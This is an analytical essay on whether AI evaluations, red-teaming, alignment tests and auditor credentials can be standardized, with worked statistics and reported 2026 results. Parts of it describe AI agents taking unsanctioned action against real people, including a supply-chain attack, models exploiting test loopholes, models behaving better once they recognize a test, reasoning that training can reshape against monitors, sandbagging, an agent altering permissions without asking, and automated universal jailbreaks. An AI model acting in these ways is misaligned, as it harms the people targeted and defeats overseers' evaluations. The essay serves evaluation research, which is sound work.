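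Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it seems. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers who can't check the reasoning can still see how much of it they are taking on trust.

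A reporting rule should also cover where scores come from. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. They had rerun the rivals under the same set-up in only eight. When scores are copied, a four-point lead over a rival could come from the model or from different test conditions. Sometimes copying is the only option, but developers could at least mark the copied scores.

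### The statistics of repeated attempts

Suppose two teams test whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. One team sees 3 successes in 10 attempts, and the other sees 60 in 200. Both could report a success rate of 30%, but their evidence is very different. One standard way to show this is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

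Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 11% to 60% for the first team and 24% to 37% for the second. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 40% of the time, only the second team has good evidence that this model is below that threshold.

A standard would have to name the formula for the confidence interval. Another common one, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10. Either is defensible, but a developer shouldn't be able to choose between them after seeing the results.

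The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the second team made 20 attempts at each of 10 tasks. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, so the later attempts add less information. A common correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 14% to 52%. The team would have learned more from 200 different tasks.

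Comparing many models also makes some differences look meaningful by luck, since nine models make 36 pairs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyses a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and finds that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model that handles several AI models and related questions together. The paper applies it to six models that answered the same 1,497 questions, and concludes that claims about their ranking hold up only if the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

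According to Chandrahas, the statistical methods for comparing models are well established, but most people who compare models still report one accuracy figure for each and declare the higher one better. This gap between known methods and common practice is a strong case for codification. A developer could still run a small test several times and publish the most flattering result. To prevent that, a standard could require evaluators to set the number of attempts in advance and report every run.

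These intervals do not account for unreliable grading. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, the developers had another AI model grade the same 100 replies four times. The grader judged 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable, even though its randomness was set to zero. A standard on repeated attempts should therefore also cover repeated grading and require evaluators to compare automated grades with human ones.

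### Levels of access

The European Union's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
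| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

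These access levels describe what evaluators could see. They are easy to confuse with Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

The access levels are nearly ready to be standardized as a vocabulary. An evaluator and a developer should be able to agree on whether the evaluator could see the model's internals, and the answer doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But each level combines things that can vary independently. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access, and note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with full access for four days might well learn less than a team with black-box access for two months. A standard should require evaluators to report model access, information and time separately, even if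 it also gives an overall level.

Recent access arrangements show why common terms would help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". OpenAI had promised the same kind of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the company's pilot fell far short.

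The terms of OpenAI's pilot also vary between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", examining models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Both count as embedded assessments, so readers can infer very little from that term about what evaluators can access.

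Some of the rules surrounding evaluations could also become standard terms. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right any evaluator would want regardless of the test it runs.

It is much harder to write a rule for how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access should reduce the number of dangers that evaluators miss, which seems likely. Measuring the reduction would require separate teams to test the same models at different levels of access, followed by a count of what the teams with less access missed. Until that is done, a rule such as "AL2 for every major release" would rest mostly on expert opinion.

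### Certifying a management system

Codification has gone furthest for management systems. An auditor checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 looks at matters such as who is responsible for AI risks, how the company assesses them, and whether staff follow its procedures. Auditors have done similar work on quality and information security for decades. A requirement to assess risks before a release can also remain usable for many generations of models, because it doesn't specify which test to run.

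Accreditation is meant to make auditors' work consistent. UKAS formed a technical committee to define good certification of AI management, and hired specialists to help. Its assessors also watch certification bodies' auditors at work, in what are called witnessed assessments. In September 2025 these were under way in Britain, the United States, China and India. Witnessing is a sensible way to judge skills that an auditor can't fully write down. Having two certification bodies sometimes audit the same company, without seeing each other's findings, would provide stronger evidence of consistency.

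The certificate provides much less information about any particular model. Suppose a company's procedures require a biology test before each release. Staff give the model a 50-question quiz, file the score, and get a manager's signature. An auditor could find all of this in order even if the quiz measured textbook knowledge and missed whether the model could give practical help to someone making a pathogen. A customer could not learn from the certificate whether the score was accurate, whether testers had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, or whether the latest model was safer than the previous one.

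There is no harm in a company knowing the requirements in advance if it responds by managing its risks better. The danger is what Power calls decoupling, where the company satisfies the auditor without changing how it operates. Customers cannot tell from a certificate on the company's website how hard the auditor looked for this.

### Three written codes

Three organizations have published guidance on how to run or commission evaluations. The most detailed is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 for outside evaluators. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union.

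It covers only existing tests that software can mark automatically, and mainly tests of capability. It excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. This narrow scope probably explains how ten members agreed on so much detail.

One of the most specific rules covers how evaluators adjust prompts and settings. Evaluators who try many prompts and report the best score on the same questions will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The network therefore tells them to divide the questions into separate sets, with a handful (perhaps two to five) for early exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

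This rule protects against one error but increases sampling error. If a test has 200 questions and evaluators keep 25% for the final score, that score is based on 50 questions. A model that answers 15 of them correctly scores 30%, with a Wilson interval of about 19% to 44%. With the same percentage correct on all 200 questions, the interval would be about 24% to 37%. The network recognizes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. It would be a mistake for a later standard to require those percentages.

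The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives more general guidance. It recommends using experts in the relevant field, trying several versions of each prompt, and testing the complete system as well as the model. It also suggests publishing some of a test's questions and hiding the rest, so that outsiders can judge the test but developers can't train on all of it.

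In a later report, the Frontier Model Forum says third-party assessors can check a developer's own work, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The Forum says it is describing current practice, not prescribing standards. It leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer, which gives the company being assessed a lot of control.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about matching a test to the claim it is meant to support. An evaluator might claim that a model can do something, that one model is better than another, or that a safeguard can withstand attack. Each kind of claim needs a different harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software that let the model carry out a task. Evaluators should keep conditions the same when comparing models, but use the strongest credible set-up when finding out what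 one model can do, even if it suits that model unusually well.

OpenAI gives good evidence that these choices matter. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Even a narrow confidence interval that was accurate at 10 million tokens would have been a poor guide to the model's limits. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed the cases in which the model had exploited loopholes.

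The three organizations leave different amounts to judgement:

| Source | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A stated purpose; separate questions for tuning and scoring; repeated trials; uncertainty estimates; full logs; labelled versions of each test | Which tests to use; how many trials to run; how far to tailor prompts to a model; what to cut when money is short |
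| Frontier Model Forum | A common vocabulary for the purposes of outside assessment, and general advice on design and disclosure | Almost everything about a particular assessment, including when it happens and how deep it goes |
| OpenAI | The kind of set-up each claim needs; a list of what to report, including tools, budget and checks for cheating | Which set-up is the strongest credible one; how large a budget is enough; how to test for misalignment |

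The papers agree most about records. Evaluators should report what they were trying to measure and under what conditions, and keep or disclose enough for others to examine the result. The papers say much less about how much testing is enough, or which test a company should have to pass.

When the network's members met in San Diego in late 2025, they agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or on what evaluators with limited money should do first. The July 2026 document still lists the second question as open. It matters a great deal because most outside evaluators will have limited money.

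OpenAI's playbook also has a commercial side, because the company asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The request is sensible because many customers will use the models that way, and a bare interface could understate the models' abilities. But Abdu and Jacobs would probably notice that a developer is specifying part of the equipment for testing its own products. A standards body that adopted the idea could require "the interface that most users have" without naming a brand.

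A standard can allow new tests if it specifies how evaluators should change them. When METR added tasks to its time-horizon test and moved it to different software, it announced the change and retested models on the new version. People could then compare old and new models on the same version of the test. A rule requiring evaluators to announce changes and retest models would remain useful after the current tasks had become too easy.

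### Audits of whole systems

There is less agreement on how to audit a whole system than a single model. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, includes a model, patient records, a screen and a doctor who may not follow the model's advice. The system could fail even if each part works well by itself.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed the literature on auditing such combinations, screening 4,259 documents and keeping 58. Together, these contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and assessed 33 qualities, about seven per document. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed or outlined an audit instead of applying an existing method (65.5% in the paper's results, "over 66%" in its discussion).

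Many of the 33 qualities are broad, such as transparency, trust and fairness. Technical performance was the most common, appearing in 69% of the documents. However, auditors sometimes measured only the model and presented the result as a finding about the whole system. Qualities specific to how parts fit together were rare. Only about 10% of the documents assessed compatibility, which includes whether connected software versions match.

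Variety alone doesn't prove that a field is immature. About a third of the documents concerned healthcare and another 12% hiring, and a hospital and a recruiter should probably not use the same audit. The literature search was done in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it may have missed what firms do for clients. It is more worrying that so few of the proposals had become methods that other people used. A committee that wanted to standardize system audits would have plenty of designs to choose from, but little evidence about which ones find faults.

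Some parts of an audit could still be standardized. Davis and colleagues point to aerospace, where auditors must be independent, follow a traceable process and test the whole system for system-level faults. An AI standard could require an auditor to define the system's boundary, list the connected parts and say which connections nobody tested. This reporting rule would have shown which audits measured only a model.

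### Trials between laboratories

The best way to settle many of these questions is to have several laboratories test the same model separately, using the same written procedure and without help from the people who wrote it. The last condition matters because written instructions often seem complete to people who already know how to do the work, as Collins's study of laser builders illustrates.

Suppose five laboratories each make 200 independent attempts at the same set of tasks and report success rates of 12%, 25%, 31%, 44% and 58%. The average is 34%. If chance were the only source of variation, the standard deviation between laboratories would be about 3.4 percentage points, but here it is 17.7. Since variances add, the part that comes from differences between the laboratories is

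√(17.7² − 3.4²) ≈ 17.4 percentage points

Nearly all the variation comes from something the laboratories did differently. If each made 2,000 attempts, their confidence intervals would be much narrower, but their results would still disagree. They would need to compare their procedures, find the cause (perhaps one allowed the model more time), specify that condition in the instructions and repeat the test with new laboratories.

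If the laboratories' results agreed, the procedure would be repeatable, though it could still measure the wrong thing. The organizers could include some models with a dangerous ability that they had already confirmed by other means, and count how often the laboratories missed it. They could repeat the trial a year later with newer models to see whether the test still worked. To check for gaming, they could give a developer the procedure in advance and compare its model's scores on the published tasks with its scores on similar hidden ones.

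Such trials would be expensive, and keeping the model the same is hard. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, which are often difficult to get. The international network warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different settings, which sometimes weaken it. It would be easiest to start with an open-weight model, since every laboratory could have the same file, but each would still have to check that it was running the model correctly.

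A standards body could publish a test procedure along with how much its results vary between laboratories. A customer who saw a score of 30% would then know whether another competent laboratory might have reported 27% or 50%.

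## Why red-teaming and alignment tests resist a fixed procedure

Laboratories could run a trial like that on a multiple-choice test fairly soon. Elicitation, red-teaming and alignment tests would be much harder, because each fails at least one of the five questions. Elicitation fails on known error, since evaluators can't tell how far a score falls short of what the model could do. Red-teaming fails on agreement, because two teams given the same model may find different flaws. Alignment tests fail on gaming, because a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual. Tests of frontier abilities may also fail on durability, since models are outgrowing them faster than committees usually revise standards.

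### Elicitation gives a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't give it enough time, the right tools or a good prompt. An elicitation result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and the evaluator's effort and skill determine how close the bound is to that ability.

Running more attempts doesn't fix this. In the earlier example, 60 successes in 200 attempts gave a fairly narrow interval, but a second team with better tools might get 110 successes on the same tasks, for an interval of about 48% to 62%. The first team's statistics are correct, but its interval applies only to attacks using its own tools, and an attacker with better ones could succeed much more often.

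The computing budget also affects test results, as in the simulated network that OpenAI cited. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the usual caps on computing changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A standard that set a fixed cap would therefore partly determine the result.

Evaluators with limited money also have to trade budget per attempt against number of attempts. When AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it gave some of the older ones 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 million tokens, which buys either 50 attempts at 10 million or five at 100 million. If the model never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

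1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 6% for 50 attempts and 45% for five. Fifty short attempts therefore measure the risk from an attacker who gives up early more precisely than five long ones measure the risk from a patient attacker, who is probably the bigger worry.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is a lower bound on capability only after someone has removed the successes the model got by exploiting the test, and a checklist of known tricks won't catch new ones.

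Evaluators have already turned some of this work into procedure. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Around the same time, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" as part of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A standard could easily include such a checklist, and probably should. But the answers come from the developer, and METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

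A standard could also require evaluators to plot the model's score against the effort they put in, and to state whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Readers could then tell whether the score had levelled off or the evaluators had run out of money first. Even a flat curve wouldn't prove that the model had reached its limit, because someone may later think of a better way to set up the task.

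### Finding what is not on the list

If a standard listed every attack for a red team to try, developers could block those attacks in advance, and the exercise would turn into a benchmark.

Once a red-teamer has found an attack, however, others can rerun it after each change to the model to check that the old failure hasn't come back. Software engineers call this regression testing. Two laboratories that run the same saved attack on the same model should get similar results, so a committee could standardize this part of red-teaming now.

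An incident at AISI shows how an unexpected failure can become a routine test. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on something the target relies on, such as a software supplier. By late September AISI had also published a new simulated evaluation of this behaviour, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Evaluators can now run a test like this on every new model, but AISI's staff were apparently testing for something else when the original failure happened.

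Passing a regression test means that an old attack no longer works. It is weak evidence that new attacks will fail, especially if the developer trained the model on the saved attacks.

#### Would two red teams agree?

Knowing how far independent red teams agree when they attack the same model would help in judging whether the search itself could be standardized, but there is very little public evidence on this. The British and American government institutes, for example, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly, so their assessment can't show whether they would have reached the same findings separately.

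The tests of GPT-6 Astra are a little more informative, because AISI and the private evaluator Irregular each measured its hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run that finished. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. These results don't contradict each other, since the tests were different, and neither was open-ended red-teaming. Still, a regulator who asked each evaluator whether the model had beaten that evaluator's hardest test would have heard yes from AISI and no from Irregular.

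Irregular's results also suggest that experts struggle to predict which challenges will be hard for a model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 30% of Medium challenges and 39% of Hard ones. Some of this may be chance, but a rule such as "extra safeguards for any model that passes the Medium level" would need difficulty levels that better predict how often models succeed.

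A proper study of agreement wouldn't be complicated. Two teams would attack the same model for the same length of time without talking to each other, and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap. Here the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60 flaws

The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so they have probably missed about half. If 12 flaws had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 25, and the teams would have found all but two.

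The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Someone also has to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw. But even a rough estimate would be more useful than a list of 20 flaws with no indication of how many are left.

### When the model knows it is a test

An alignment test checks how a model tends to behave, particularly when it could act against the wishes of its users or developer. For example, testers might leave a password where an AI agent will find it, then see whether the agent uses it without permission. If the agent leaves the password alone, it may be trustworthy, or it may have recognized the test.

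Models seem to recognize some tests. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have described signs of evaluation awareness in several recent models, sometimes more than in the previous model. In April 2026 AISI reported that, when it ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Test environments can therefore contain many clues, but the experiment doesn't establish that a model would behave differently after finding them.

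If models do behave differently, the effect on test results could be serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of real situations, recognizes a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The test will show a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − *a*) × *r*

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time but always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them. If its successor misbehaves 8% of the time but recognizes 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.8% of them. The newer model looks slightly safer although it is more dangerous. Running a thousand more of the same tests would make both figures more precise without correcting this error.

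Evaluators can't correct for this unless they know *a*. They can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but not how often it notices and doesn't mention it.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial check for deliberate underperformance. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check may not keep working. In April 2026 METR reported that a small amount of extra training made four models better at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Their average success rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike the ones they had trained on. Both figures are low, but a standard that relied on written reasoning would require measuring this again for every new generation of models.

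Publishing the test scenarios could make matters worse, because they may end up in the training data for later models. But if a standards body kept them secret, outsiders would have to trust whoever wrote them.

It can also be hard to define what counts as a failure in an alignment test. Suppose an agent finds that a broken permission setting is blocking its work, and repairs the setting without asking. Some users would call this initiative, and others a security breach. A committee could settle the question for one company's agents by writing down what those agents may do, but settling it for every model and customer would be much harder.

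### How quickly a test wears out

METR measures a model's abilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

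Suppose a standards body revises a standard every three years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, then between one edition and the next they would grow by a factor of

2^(36/3.6) = 2^10 = 1,024

A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Any task that was just hard enough when the committee chose it would be far too easy by the next edition.

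The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain. AISI makes similar estimates for hacking tasks, using a stricter success rate of 80%. Its estimated doubling time for models with a fixed token limit fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over three years, doubling every eight months implies about 23-fold growth, while doubling every 4.7 months implies about 200-fold growth. Newer models then exceeded the 4.7-month trend too.

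#### Task length and the life of a method

The thousandfold figure describes the length of tasks, and methods don't become obsolete at the same rate. The formula for a confidence interval works as well for a 27,000-hour task as for a one-minute task. A benchmark stops being useful when nearly all the models people care about pass it, so how long it lasts depends on how hard its tasks are. On METR's trend, a test with tasks of up to 1,000 hours would challenge the best models for about 19 months.

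Nobody is likely to pay many skilled people to spend 1,000 hours on a test task, so the difficulty of such tasks would be largely guesswork. METR already has this problem with much shorter tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR employee Ajeya Cotra, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, few of them were long, and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of measuring it.

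Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. For these systems, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ten doublings of the time horizon could mean much more progress in one part of the scale than in another.

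The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's pace, that is only about four months of progress, so it hardly affects a three-year projection. The same error would matter a great deal to a developer if a law applied to every model with a horizon above 24 hours.

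Ramez Naam doubts that such projections describe real work at all. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If Naam is right, a test made of messy, realistic work might stay useful considerably longer than a coding test. It would also be harder to score, so a committee that chose it might have to accept less agreement between laboratories.

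#### A range that took five months to build

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that models try to break into, are more direct evidence of how long a test remains useful. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs in November, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range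 to hold for a lot longer."

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate, and GPT-6 Astra's interval is almost the same. AISI can still compare them on speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The range is also still useful for testing weaker models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. It could show, for example, when a model that anyone can download reaches this level.

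The models had some advantages that real attackers usually lack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. That error should worry anyone who wants to write the procedure down, because AISI made it despite having five months, a specialist partner and an outside review.

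### Codifying the search

Some of the search for flaws is becoming a procedure anyway, because software can do it. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. AISI reported that it works against the best-defended systems. The results of such a tool depend much less on one person's skill, and a laboratory can record which version it used, against which target and for how long, so that another laboratory can repeat the attack.

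AI agents may take this further. According to Constantin, the models in the Zero Energy tests formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Skilled red-teamers do the same. At $168 each, 100 such runs would cost about $17,000 in model usage, so a standard could reasonably require many.

But the models in these tests had a clear goal, and AISI could easily check whether they had reached it. Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which requires a sense of what is worth testing. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, models seem much better at reaching a stated goal than at choosing one.

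Automation could also make agreement between laboratories misleading. If every laboratory used the same attacking model, their results would match closely, and they might all miss the same flaw. Developers would learn to block the attacks that model used most. A standard could reduce both problems by requiring at least two unrelated attack tools and some time for people to try attacks of their own choosing.

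Other fields codify this kind of work without deciding in advance what it should find. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems, and the two sides usually agree beforehand on the scope, the dates and what the testers must leave alone. The client may ask for particular qualifications, and the report often follows a set format, but nobody tells the testers which vulnerability to look for. Air-accident investigators similarly have rules for preserving evidence and writing reports, but their findings aren't limited to a set list of causes.

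An equivalent standard for AI red-teaming could specify the target, the working hours, the team's skills and access, and what counts as success. Zero Energy already has some of this structure, since AISI specified the goal but planted no route to it. A finding of "no serious flaw found" would still not mean there were none, but a reader could tell whether one generalist had looked for two days or five specialists for a month.

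The standard should also require a log of every attack, including the failures, because a log makes a rough stopping rule possible. Suppose a team records 80 successful attacks, and 12 of them exploited a flaw that came up only once. A formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next successful attack will exploit a new flaw:

12 / 80 = 15%

The client could ask the team to continue until the estimate fell below 5%. But the estimate applies only if the team keeps searching in the same way. A newcomer with a different idea might find several new flaws in one morning.

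A standard like this would codify much of red-teaming, and it could be adopted before the science improves. It would make the amount of effort comparable between exercises, but there is little published evidence so far on whether the same effort from two teams gives the same protection.

### What would justify a fixed procedure

To test whether elicitation can be standardized, evaluators could keep old models and repeat the elicitation a year later with newer tools and more money. Suppose they did this for 20 models, and 19 of the later scores were within five percentage points of the originals. A standard could then require the original procedure and add a five-point safety margin. If several scores doubled instead, no sensible margin would be enough, and elicitation would have to remain research.

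Hackers, academics and ordinary users find flaws in AI models after release. The best test of a red-teaming procedure would be for developers to count how many of the serious ones the red team had already reported. A procedure that caught nine in ten, with different teams and over several generations of models, would be ready to standardize. If the share was high only when one particular red-teamer took part, a written procedure would add little, and studying what that person does would make more sense.

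Alignment tests need evidence of how often they miss a problem, and auditing games could provide it. In these games, one team hides a problem in a model and another team tries to find it. Because the organizers know which models have the problem, they can calculate how often each detection method misses it. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

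A planted problem, though, may be easier to find than one that arose by itself in training, so developers would also have to check whether models that did well in alignment tests behaved well in ordinary use. They could review a random sample of real agents' work, with customers' privacy properly protected, and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the tests. A committee would have good reason to codify the tests if they ranked ten models in roughly the right order, and then did so again for the next ten. It should wait if a model misbehaved 0.8% of the time in the tests and 8% of the time with customers.

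## What a credential could certify

A client who can't judge an AI assessment might rely on the assessor's qualifications instead. This works only if people with those qualifications tend to do the job better than people without them. But testing skill at elicitation or red-teaming takes much more work than testing knowledge of law or statistics, because someone has to build a realistic task and know the right answer to it.

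### What practitioners think assessors need

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The group included algorithm auditors, model evaluators, and people from standards bodies and from firms that sell AI governance training or certification. Those who agreed to be named included METR's head of policy and the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which both train and certify AI auditors.

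The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge (especially data science and statistics) and an understanding of law, policy, and risk management. They doubted that one person could be expert in all of these and preferred teams of specialists. But they disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and how to apply it. Part of the difficulty is that AI systems differ so much. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

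They also disagreed about who should certify assessors, and many suggested their own organization, which is a good reason to discount their enthusiasm for certification a little. However, most also wanted a government or national accreditation scheme to support it.

Almost everyone wanted agreed standards, but some complained that standards narrow the work. Their main example was New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio: the rate at which a tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. A tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on this measure but be useless to an employer. An auditor trained only to calculate the ratio might never check whether the tool can identify good applicants.

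Some interviewees also criticized standards that require only that a process exist. One auditor said a company could meet certain ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one.

Certificates for people could have a similar problem. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another said that many experienced people don't need one. If the best assessors have enough work already and skip the exam, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Customers may also assume too much. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

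#### Modular tracks

Groves and colleagues recommend splitting certification into modules. An assessor might take a track in technical testing, risk management or the legal side of assessments, and add specialisms later. Many privacy professionals already start with a general certificate in a similar way, and those who want to work in healthcare can add one for that sector. One interviewee also suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced assessors. The specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would work much like these modules.

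The main advantage of a narrow certificate is that it makes clearer what the holder hasn't shown. A bank is less likely to ask someone to assess a trading system if their certificate is in "technical testing of hiring tools" than if they are a "certified AI auditor". Examiners could also update one module without rewriting the rest.

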